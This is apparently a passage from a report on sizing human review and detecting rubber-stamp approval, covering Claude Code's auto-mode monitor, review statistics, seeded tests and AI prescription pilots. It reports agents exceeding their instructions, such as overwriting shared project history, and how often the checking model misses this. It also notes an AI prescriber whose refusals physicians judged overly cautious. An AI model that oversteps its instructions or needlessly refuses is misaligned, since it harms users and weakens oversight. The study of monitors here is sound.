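Anthropic lets software handle most approvals in Claude Code's "auto mode", the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. The agent can read files and edit the project without asking, and a second language model checks riskier actions. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. After it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

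Anthropic ran this check on the commands shown to its 1,053 testers, and it blocked 89% of the commands. Testers had refused only six of those it missed, so at least for obvious dangers, requiring hurried human approval as well would have raised the detection rate by just 0.6 percentage points.

The company also reports that, among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode. The engineer who runs several agents at once uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when an agent reviews a colleague's pull request. If others also keep manual approval for delicate work, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts helped.

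The check is less reliable when an agent goes too far while trying to help. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

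Only the user knows what they meant, so they need to make their limits clear in advance. A person who sees only the blocked actions can correct false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the check let through. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

People can also approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. A plan is easier to judge than a list of commands, but the agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do.

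Software can take over part of code review as well. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a pilot in which a second AI system from another company found a significant problem in eight of 20 pieces of work. But the pilot's software sometimes recorded a successful review when the reviewing agent had received only part of the work, and once when the agent had crashed, so someone still has to check that the automatic reviewers are working.

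Removing permission prompts can also move the bottleneck to code review. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have been the first to switch, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. One customer, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers have finished pull requests to review in the morning.

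## At what ratio of cases to reviewers does review stop carrying information?

The ratio of cases to reviewers at which review becomes worthless depends on what the reviewer has to find out about each case and how quickly the detection rate rises with time spent on it. A person who only has to see whether a photograph shows a man can decide thousands of cases a day, while one who has to read medical files may do little better than chance with a few hundred.

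### When an approval tells us nothing

An approval is informative if reviewers approve correct cases more often than wrong ones. Let s be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Reviewers approve a share 1 − s of the wrong cases and 1 − f of the correct ones. If s = f, these shares are equal, and an approval gives us no more reason to think a case is correct.

A reviewer who approves everything fits this description, since s and f are both zero. So does one who rejects a fifth of cases at random, since s and f are then both 20%. The second reviewer looks stricter, but their approvals carry no more information than the first's.

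The formula for the share of approved cases that are wrong follows directly. Of all cases, p(1 − s) are wrong and approved, and (1 − p)(1 − f) are correct and approved, so:

error rate among approvals = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are wrong and the reviewers' false alarm rate is 5%. They then approve 855 of the 900 correct cases, whatever their detection rate.

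| Detection rate | Wrong cases approved | All cases approved | Error rate among approvals | Information per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% | 0.21 bits |
| 30% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% | 0.04 bits |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10% | 0 bits |

In the last row, the reviewers still stop 50 cases, but only five of those (10%) are wrong, the same share as in the whole queue. If the detection rate fell below 5%, the approved cases would contain a higher share of wrong cases than the queue. This could happen if reviewers stopped badly spelled applications and the fraudulent ones were well written.

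### Counting the information in bits

The last column of the table uses a measure called mutual information. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains how it measures what a medical test tells a doctor, and it works the same way for a reviewer's decision. One bit is the information we get from learning how a fair coin landed. If the coin nearly always lands heads, we are less uncertain beforehand and learn less on average. For an event with probability x, the uncertainty is:

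H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

With 10% of cases wrong, our uncertainty about whether a given case is wrong is H(0.1), or 0.47 bits. A perfect review would remove all of it. An imperfect review removes:

information = H(q) − p·H(s) − (1 − p)·H(f)

Here q is the share of cases the reviewer stops, ps + (1 − p)f. H(q) is our uncertainty about whether the reviewer will stop a case. The other two terms give the uncertainty that would remain if we knew whether the case was wrong. At a detection rate of 80%, q is 12.5%, H(q) is 0.54 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 bits, which leaves a difference of 0.21 bits. When s = f, knowing whether the case was wrong doesn't help us predict the reviewer's decision, so the difference is zero.

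Most of the information comes from the cases the reviewer stops. In the first row, a stop raises the probability that a case is wrong from 10% to 64% and provides 1.24 bits, while an approval lowers it to 2.3% and provides 0.07 bits. The contrast is greater for the Israeli officers who checked only whether a target was male. In the earlier example, that check stopped ten wrongly marked women among 1,000 people. Each stop was very informative, but each approval provided less than a thousandth of a bit.

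The same reviewer also provides less information when errors are rare. With s at 80% and f at 5%, the figure drops from 0.21 bits to 0.03 if only 1% of cases are wrong. Benish notes that bits also don't measure what is at stake. Learning that a patient with a 50% chance of survival has died provides one bit, the same as learning that a coin landed heads. We can use bits to check whether a review carries any information, but to decide whether it is worth its cost, we also need to know how much harm the errors do.

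### The least time a check can take

A reviewer can only tell wrong cases from correct ones by noticing something that differs between them. As long as everything the reviewer has seen looks the same in both, the decision can't depend on whether the case is wrong, so s = f. This gives a lower bound on useful review time:

minimum time = t₀ + w/r

t₀ is the time needed to open the case and find the relevant passage, w is the number of words the reviewer has to read, and r is the reading speed. At 238 words a minute, r is about four words a second. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* measured a similar 252 words a minute.

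Practice cannot shorten the reading time very much. Brysbaert cites an estimate that the eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly each time. Brysbaert also cites a review that concluded people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, a 500-word file would take 30 seconds.

The next table leaves out the time for opening a case and thinking about it, so the real limits are lower.

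| What the reviewer has to take in | Minimum time | Most cases in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| One visible attribute of a photograph | About 1 second | 28,800 |
| A 40-word post | 10 seconds | 2,900 |
| A 500-word file | 126 seconds | 228 |
| One 50-word passage somewhere in a 2,000-word file | Up to 197 seconds | 146 |
| A 2,000-word file | 504 seconds | 57 |

The fourth row assumes that the reviewer scans for a particular word at 650 words a minute and then reads the passage normally. That only works if they know which word to look for.

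Experiments on faces support the figure of one second. In *How Fast is Famous Face Recognition?*, Barragan-Jason, Lachat and Barbeau (2012) showed 18 people photographs for a tenth of a second each and gave them one second to respond. The participants judged the person's sex correctly 93.6% of the time. With photographs from the same set, they judged whether the person was famous correctly only 74.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those judgments were also slower, because participants had to compare the face with people they knew. In *Multivoxel Patterns in Fusiform Face Area Differentiate Faces by Sex and Race*, people took an average of 0.67 seconds to sort faces by sex and were right 98% of the time.

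Experts can also make some judgments at a glance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely they would be to call the patient back. Across pairs of one image with cancer and one from a healthy woman, the typical reader rated the image with cancer higher about 81% of the time. The figure was still 56% for images taken before any sign of the later cancer was visible, compared with 50% for guessing.

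If we assume that the ratings for each group follow bell curves of equal width, these results imply that a reader who recalled 10% of healthy women would recall about half of the women with cancer, but only 14% of those whose cancer was not yet visible. A half-second look at a mammogram therefore carries information, but it would be a poor substitute for a full reading.

These first impressions are also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave them on two occasions. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet a minimum standard of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31, so a patient's result would depend heavily on which radiologist glanced at her image.

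A reviewer who has enough time can still miss an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and lists too little viewing time as one of several obstacles. Poorly designed screens, lack of training and inattention can also cause a reviewer to miss a cue. A review that takes less than the minimum time carries no information about the file, but above that minimum, only a test can show how much the reviewer catches.

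### Checking part of a long file

A reviewer who can't read a whole file may check a few of its claims and approve the file if they are true. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much such an approval is worth. In their model, an unreliable file contains a few false claims among many true ones, and the reviewer checks a random sample of the claims without error.

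Suppose a file has ten claims, two of them false, and the reviewer checks five. The chance that the first is true is 8/10, then 7/9 for the second, and so on:

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22%

The detection rate is therefore 78%. If the file has 80 claims and still only two are false, the detection rate falls to 12%. Reviewers never reject a reliable file in this model, so f = 0 in the formula for the error rate among approvals. If half of all files are unreliable, 18% of approved short files and 47% of approved long files are unreliable.

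To keep the first figure at or below 20%, the reviewer has to check five claims in a file of ten, but 40 in a file of 80. If files grow longer and reviewers still check only five claims in each, more files will pass and each pass will carry less information.

Bańka and Chudziak also simulated these checks with real claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results closely matched the formula. But the simulated reviewer looked up the correct answer for each claim, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. File length matters less if longer files also contain more errors. When 20% of claims were false at every length, the share of approved files that were unreliable rose only from 18% to 24%.

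Some errors are visible only when the reviewer compares two facts, such as a test result on one page and a diagnosis on another. A reviewer who reads a random quarter of a file will see any one fact 25% of the time, but both of two particular facts only about 6% of the time. Doubling the time, so that the reviewer reads half the file, raises these chances to 50% and 25%. The detection rate therefore doubles for errors visible from one fact and quadruples for errors that require two. This is one possible reason for the slow start of an S-shaped curve of detection against time.

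### Should every case get the same time?

An office that is short of time can hurry every case or skip some. Srivastava and colleagues solved a simple version of this problem in 2010. A reviewer has total time T for N similar cases, gains one point for each correct decision and loses nothing for a wrong one. Accuracy after t seconds follows an S-shaped curve, f(t). (In their paper, f stands for this curve and has nothing to do with false alarms.) They concluded that the best plan is to give m of the cases equal time, T/m, and skip the rest, with m chosen to maximise:

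m·f(T/m)

Under the best plan, an extra second is worth the same on every case that gets any time. Otherwise, the reviewer could gain by moving a second from one case to another. An S-shaped curve can have the same slope at two points, one where it is getting steeper and one where it is flattening. Stopping where the curve is getting steeper is wasteful, because the next second would be worth more than the last. The cases that get time should therefore all reach the same point on the flattening part. This holds for symmetrical curves like the ones below, but with a very lopsided curve, it can be better to spend a little leftover time on one more case.

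In one example, a person has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the probability of a correct decision after t seconds on a task is f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)). Spending three seconds on each task would produce 1.2 correct decisions on average. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which would produce 3.7.

Skipped tasks earn nothing in this model, but in most review queues a skipped case is probably correct anyway. It is therefore more useful to count how many wrong cases the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 1,000 cases, 100 of which are wrong, and that the detection rate after t seconds is:

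s(t) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−(t − 120)/20))

The numbers are invented, but a curve like this could describe a task in which the reviewer needs about two minutes to find and compare the important facts. The reviewer picks the cases at random.

| Time per case | Cases reviewed | Wrong cases among them | Detection rate | Wrong cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.8 seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 0.9% | About 1 |
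| 60 seconds | 480 | 48 | 4% | 2 |
| 120 seconds | 240 | 24 | 45% | 11 |
| 160 seconds | 180 | 18 | 79% | 14 |
| 240 seconds | 120 | 12 | 90% | 11 |

Spending equal time on all 1,000 cases wastes almost the whole day. The reviewer catches about 14 times as many errors by skipping 820 cases and spending the day on the other 180, though 86 of the 100 errors still get through. Giving every case 160 seconds would take more than 44 hours of review a day, or between five and six reviewers.

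The opposite plan is best if each extra second is worth less than the one before it, right from the start. Take one case that has had 40 seconds and another that has had 20. Moving a second from the first to the second gains more than it loses, and this stays true until both have had 30. Srivastava and colleagues note that equal time is always best on such a curve. For example, suppose that:

s(t) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/60))

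The reviewer now catches 34 wrong cases by spending 28.8 seconds on each of the 1,000, but only 15 by spending 160 seconds on each of 180. An office that doesn't know which curve describes its work could easily choose the wrong plan.

Delay also matters because a waiting case can lose value. When Srivastava and colleagues added a cost for waiting, the best time per case on an S-shaped curve fell as the cost rose, until it reached a minimum beyond the steepest part of the curve. If the cost rose further, it was better to skip the case. A manager under pressure could follow the same rule by shortening reviews a little, but never below the time they need to be effective.

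Real cases also differ in importance and difficulty, which makes the best plan harder to find. No known method always finds it quickly when there are many cases, but in 2013 Srivastava and colleagues described a method guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best possible total. An office could use it only if it knew the curve for each kind of case.

### Why no ratio works everywhere

One possible universal limit compares the time available with the time needed. Naito calls this the coverage ratio, C/(VL), and argues that oversight becomes nominal once the ratio stays below one. In the examples above, 160 seconds per case gives a detection rate of 79% on one curve and 84% on the other. If we take 160 seconds as the time each case requires, 1,000 cases need 160,000 seconds. The reviewer has 28,800, so the coverage ratio is 0.18.

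With equal time per case, this reviewer catches about 1% of errors on the S-shaped curve and 34% on the other. Naito's description fits the first result but not the second. Even on the S-shaped curve, the reviewer can provide real information about 180 cases by skipping the others. A coverage ratio below one means the office cannot review everything properly, but it doesn't measure how much the review is still worth.

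The number of cases per reviewer is even less informative, because it changes with the length of the task. If every step took a tenth of the time, the best time per case would be 16 seconds, and the same reviewer could handle 1,800 cases a day instead of 180. The limit also depends on how common the errors are and how long each kind takes to find.

The answer also depends on how the cases are sorted. If software could pick 180 cases in which errors were twice as common as in the whole queue, the reviewer would catch about 29 errors instead of 14. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems discover new knowledge, similarly concludes that the best division of effort between generating candidate discoveries and verifying them depends on how well the system ranks the candidates, so no formula works for every system.

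### When a weak review helps and when it harms

A weak review can still be worth its cost. Suppose each error a reviewer catches saves $1,000, each false alarm costs $100, and each review costs $10. If 10% of cases are wrong and the false alarm rate is 5%, reviewers who catch 30% of the errors save $30,000 per 1,000 cases. False alarms cost $4,500 and the reviews cost $10,000, which leaves a gain of $15,500. If reviewers catch only 5% of the errors, the office loses $9,500. If they catch 30% but only 1% of cases are wrong, it loses about $12,000.

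The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, applies a similar test. It calls human oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" rather than being a symbolic gesture (EDPS, 2025). By that standard, a detection rate slightly above the false alarm rate doesn't make review effective if the false alarms do more harm than the caught errors would have done.

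Weak review can do further harm when other people trust the approvals too much. Suppose a company gains $1 by acting on a correct case and loses $19 by acting on a wrong one. Bańka and Chudziak show that the company should act only if the probability that the case is correct is at least the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 19/20, or 95%.

| What the company does with 1,000 cases | Result |
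|---|---|
| Acts on none of them | $0 |
| Acts on all of them without review | −$1,000 |
| Acts on those approved at a detection rate of 80% | +$475 |
| Acts on those approved at a detection rate of 30% | −$475 |

These figures use the same base rate and false alarm rate as before and leave out the cost of the reviews. Whether the weak review helps a company depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have acted on every case, the review cuts its losses by more than half. If it would have acted on none, the review costs it $475, because the company treats approvals that are 92% reliable as good enough.

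The people who prepare the cases may also become less careful because they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. If this raised the base rate from 10% to 13%, a review with a detection rate of 30% would leave 9.9% of approved cases wrong. That is almost the same as the 10% that would be wrong with more careful preparation and no review.

Review can become less careful without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this loss of scrutiny "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails. People who rely on the approvals may go on trusting them as much as they did when reviewers had more time.

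Skipping cases openly avoids some of this false assurance. In the example with the S-shaped curve, the office could mark 820 cases as unreviewed, so that anyone using them would know to expect about 10% to be wrong. If the reviewer hurried through all 1,000, nearly as many errors would remain among the approved cases, but each would have a person's approval. An office can't always skip cases, however. In Arizona, a medical director must individually review every medical-necessity denial, so an insurer whose directors run out of time has to hire more of them or deny fewer claims.

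## How can a review step be sized, and how can an empty one be detected?

If an office receives 10,000 cases a day and each needs two minutes of review, its reviewers have 333 hours of work a day. At six productive hours per reviewer, the office needs 56 reviewers at work. If holidays and illness keep each reviewer away on 15% of working days, it needs a staff of 66. It also needs some spare capacity, because a team sized for the average day can clear a backlog only on days with fewer cases than average.

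### Ten reviewers instead of 56

Ten reviewers together have 60 hours a day. They could give every case 22 seconds, or give 1,800 cases the full two minutes. Suppose that 2% of cases are wrong and that a two-minute review catches 80% of those. The office has four main choices.

| Choice | Wrong cases caught per day | Wrong decisions that take effect per day | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
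| Review 1,800 cases at random | 29 | 171 | 8,200 people get an unreviewed decision, 164 of them a wrong one |
| Review the 1,800 riskiest cases, if these contain 60% of the errors | 96 | 104 | 8,200 people get an unreviewed decision, 80 of them a wrong one |
| Review every case and let the queue grow | 29 | 7 | Everyone waits; after 20 working days, a new case faces a 91-day queue |
| Automate only 1,800 cases a day | 29 | 7 | 8,200 people a day use an older, slower process or get no service |

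Selecting cases by risk catches the most errors, but only if the software can tell which cases are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 cases a day, reviewing the additional 960 cases would take more than five extra reviewers.

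Risk-based selection is also unfair to people whose cases the software wrongly rates as safe, because nobody reviews those cases. The office can limit this by reserving 200 of the 1,800 daily reviews for randomly chosen low-risk cases. In 20 days it would review 4,000 such cases and about 40 would be wrong, which should be enough to reveal a common type of error that the software misses.

A growing queue is tolerable only during a temporary surge. A smaller automated process may have fewer drawbacks than it seems to, because some decisions don't need to be made. Before Cigna added the nerve test to its list, it paid every claim for the test, so it had no denials to review.

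### Measuring the time a case needs

The two minutes in this calculation were an assumption. To replace it with a measurement, an office can put seeded cases in the queue, randomly assign reviewers to different time limits and compare how many of the planted errors they catch. It should plant correct cases too, or it can't measure false alarms. The results might look like this, with invented detection rates and the same 200 wrong cases a day:

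| Time per case | Reviewers needed | Detection rate | Errors caught per day | Extra hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10 | 10% | 20 | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 28 | 35% | 70 | 2.2 |
| 2 minutes | 56 | 80% | 160 | 1.9 |
| 4 minutes | 112 | 86% | 172 | 28 |

Two minutes is a sensible choice here unless preventing one error is worth 28 hours of work. The office needs about 290 planted errors at each speed to reliably distinguish an 80% detection rate from a 70% one.

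The source of the planted errors matters as much as their number. Mistakes that reviewers caught in the past are probably easier to notice than the ones they missed, so a test built from them would overstate the detection rate. Errors found by accident, on appeal or in a careful second review make a harder test.

### Fictitious weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports continuously test their security screeners with seeded cases. Software called threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports a prohibited item and, if so, tells them whether it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

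Some of the inserted images are much harder to spot than others, so a good screener can get a poor score through bad luck. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a screener takes k times as many tests, reliability rises from r₁ to:

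r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a k of 3.9, or about 360 tests. By the last half-year, most screeners scored so highly that telling them apart that well would have taken 728 tests each, and nobody had taken that many.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items in 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. This is good evidence that seeded cases measure a real skill. But screeners found inserted images more often than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real items.

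### What seeded cases can miss

The scores are higher partly because people can recognise some of the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each, with four images of each object, and an average screener took 345 tests per half-year. If an object was never replaced, someone who stayed for all four years would have seen it about five or six times. Reviewers could also recognise a planted insurance claim, for example if the patient had no earlier records.

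Few reviewers see enough test cases for a precise score. If 3% of the cases in the office's queue were seeded tests, each of the 56 reviewers would get about five a day and need a month to reach 100. Even then, a reviewer who caught 80 of the 100 could have a true detection rate between about 71% and 87%. Reviewing the tests would take the office ten hours a day, nearly the work of two people.

The airport's scores also left out false alarms, so a screener who rejected nearly everything would have had an excellent score. The system counted rejected bags that contained no test image, but this count didn't measure false alarms because many of those bags broke a rule, such as the limit on liquids.

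Finally, seeding changes the behaviour it measures. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, and one in 34 bags at this airport contained a test. Improving detection is partly the purpose of the system, but an office that runs tests for a month and then stops can't assume detection will stay as high. Buser and colleagues add that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it didn't contain a test. They recommend keeping covert tests as well.

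### Signs of an empty review in the logs

An office can search its existing records for signs that reviewers are approving cases without examining them. Each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Times shorter than anyone needs to read the file | The reviewer did not read the whole file while it was open | The answer was visible at a glance, or the reviewer had read the file elsewhere |
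| Almost identical times for different cases | Something other than the case set the pace, such as a script or a minimum time | The cases are very similar, or the system rounds its times |
| Many approvals within a minute | The reviewer signed a batch | The reviewer studied the cases first and signed them together |
| No reversals | The reviewer stops almost nothing | Almost nothing in the queue is wrong |
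| Equal error rates in reviewed and unreviewed cases | Review is not removing errors | The office sends riskier cases to review |

Records of which documents the reviewer opened can settle many doubts about short times and bursts. For reversals, the office can calculate how likely a period without any would be. A reviewer who handles 180 cases a day, 2% of them wrong, and catches 80% of the errors would reverse about three cases a day. Such a reviewer has a 5% chance of reversing none in a day, but only about a one in two million chance of reversing none in a five-day week. A week without reversals therefore means that the queue has far fewer errors than the office thinks or that the reviewer isn't finding them. A reversal quota would spoil this test, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct cases.

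A low reversal rate on appeal proves less because, as TSPA points out, users may have given up appealing.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases is the most direct of the five, provided that the cases to be reviewed are chosen at random. If review cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, about 720 cases in each group are enough to show it. An office with too few reviewers already leaves some cases unreviewed. Where every case normally gets a review, withholding it from some people is hard to justify unless mistakes are minor and reversible.

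### A second review of random cases

Except for the last, these signs don't show how many decisions are wrong. The strongest test is to have someone else thoroughly review a random sample of finished cases. The cases are real, so nobody can recognise a test, and the sample includes people who never appealed. The second reviewer should have plenty of time and not know the first decision, since people tend to follow an answer they have already seen.

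In the example, about 0.4% of approved cases are wrong if the first review works and 2% if it is empty, so a sample of 500 approvals would contain about two errors if the review works and ten if it is empty. If the office fails the review when the sample contains six or more errors, it will fail a working review about 2% of the time and pass an empty one about 7% of the time. At ten minutes per case, checking the sample takes 83 hours, little more than 1% of the time the office spends on first reviews in a month.

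If only one case in 1,000 is wrong, the second-review sample has to grow to 10,000 cases for the same certainty. Testing 56 reviewers separately, with 500 cases each, would take 28,000 cases. It is more practical to use second reviews to judge the whole step and seeded cases to compare individuals.

Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it catches. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the errors the first missed, because both rely on the same incomplete record, 14% get past both. Two reviewers who had both looked at the old intelligence on the school in Minab would probably have agreed.

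### Floors, caps, rotation and second readers

Organisations that want more careful reviews usually choose from four remedies, and none has strong evidence from offices like the one in the example.

| Remedy | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time floor | Colonoscopy trials in which doctors found more growths when assigned more time | Reviewers can wait out the clock; a seven-minute policy did not raise detection |
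| Caseload cap | Cytologists work under a legal cap, but there is little evidence of what it changed | Employers can change how they count cases |
| Rotation | Radiologists found fewer polyps later in a series of scans | Nobody knows the best interval |
| Independent second reader | Catches some errors the first reader missed | Can double the cost, and both may miss the same errors |

The EU requires airport screeners to rotate after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes during that time, so the limit may be too short or too long.

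Second readers are most useful when they consult something the first reader did not. Wang and colleagues cite a study that compared two ways of combining automated checks on payments. One counted the checks that approved a payment, and the other counted the independent sources of evidence that supported it. At the same level of safety, the first blocked 7.4% of correct payments and the second blocked 0.9%.

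A cap gives reviewers time without forcing them to spend it on easy cases, so it is usually a better choice than a floor. But neither ensures that reviewers look carefully, and an office that adopts one still needs second reviews to find out whether it helped.

### Utah's move from every case to a sample

Since October 2026, Nolla Health has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne creams to adults and human review decreases in three stages. According to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO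 AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes a single physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last.

Before each move, the AI has to reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. This is a sensible way to use limited review time, but 100 patients are too few for precise estimates. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, that upper limit falls to 0.6%.

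A 10% sample may also contain too few cases. With 200 prescriptions a month, it would contain only 20. If 5% of prescriptions were wrong, the sample would contain no errors in about a third of months.

Utah's earlier pilot shows how hard it is to measure agreement. There, an AI made by Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, company physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

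The 97% figure is biased upward because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the other cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the renewals. A blind second review of a random sample would avoid this bias.

Utah's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires separate physician agreement rates for the AI's approvals and refusals. Physicians agreed with only 69% of the refusals and called the rest overly cautious. A combined rate of about 85% would have hidden the difference between approvals and refusals. Seven months after the partnership began, physicians were still reviewing every request.

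### Proofs that a computer can check

An office can also reduce the time each case needs by having a computer check part of it. AI systems now produce mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and many of the 2026 papers come with a version written for a proof checker such as Lean. The author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before.

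Once Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician no longer has to search it for gaps, but still has to check that the formal theorem means the same thing as the result in the paper. Suppose the result is about all objects of a certain kind, but because of a mistake in the formal definition, no such objects exist. Lean will accept the proof, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. The mathematician also has to check that the author did not add the hard part as an assumption.

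If a computer checks a 60-page proof, a human reviewer needs to read only the theorem and definitions. If these fill three pages and each page takes an hour, the review falls from 60 hours to three. The reviewer skips only what the computer has checked, unlike someone who hurries through all 60 pages. This saves time only where people can state exactly what counts as correct. An insurer can have software check that two codes match, but "medically necessary" has no formal definition that a computer could apply to a patient's history.
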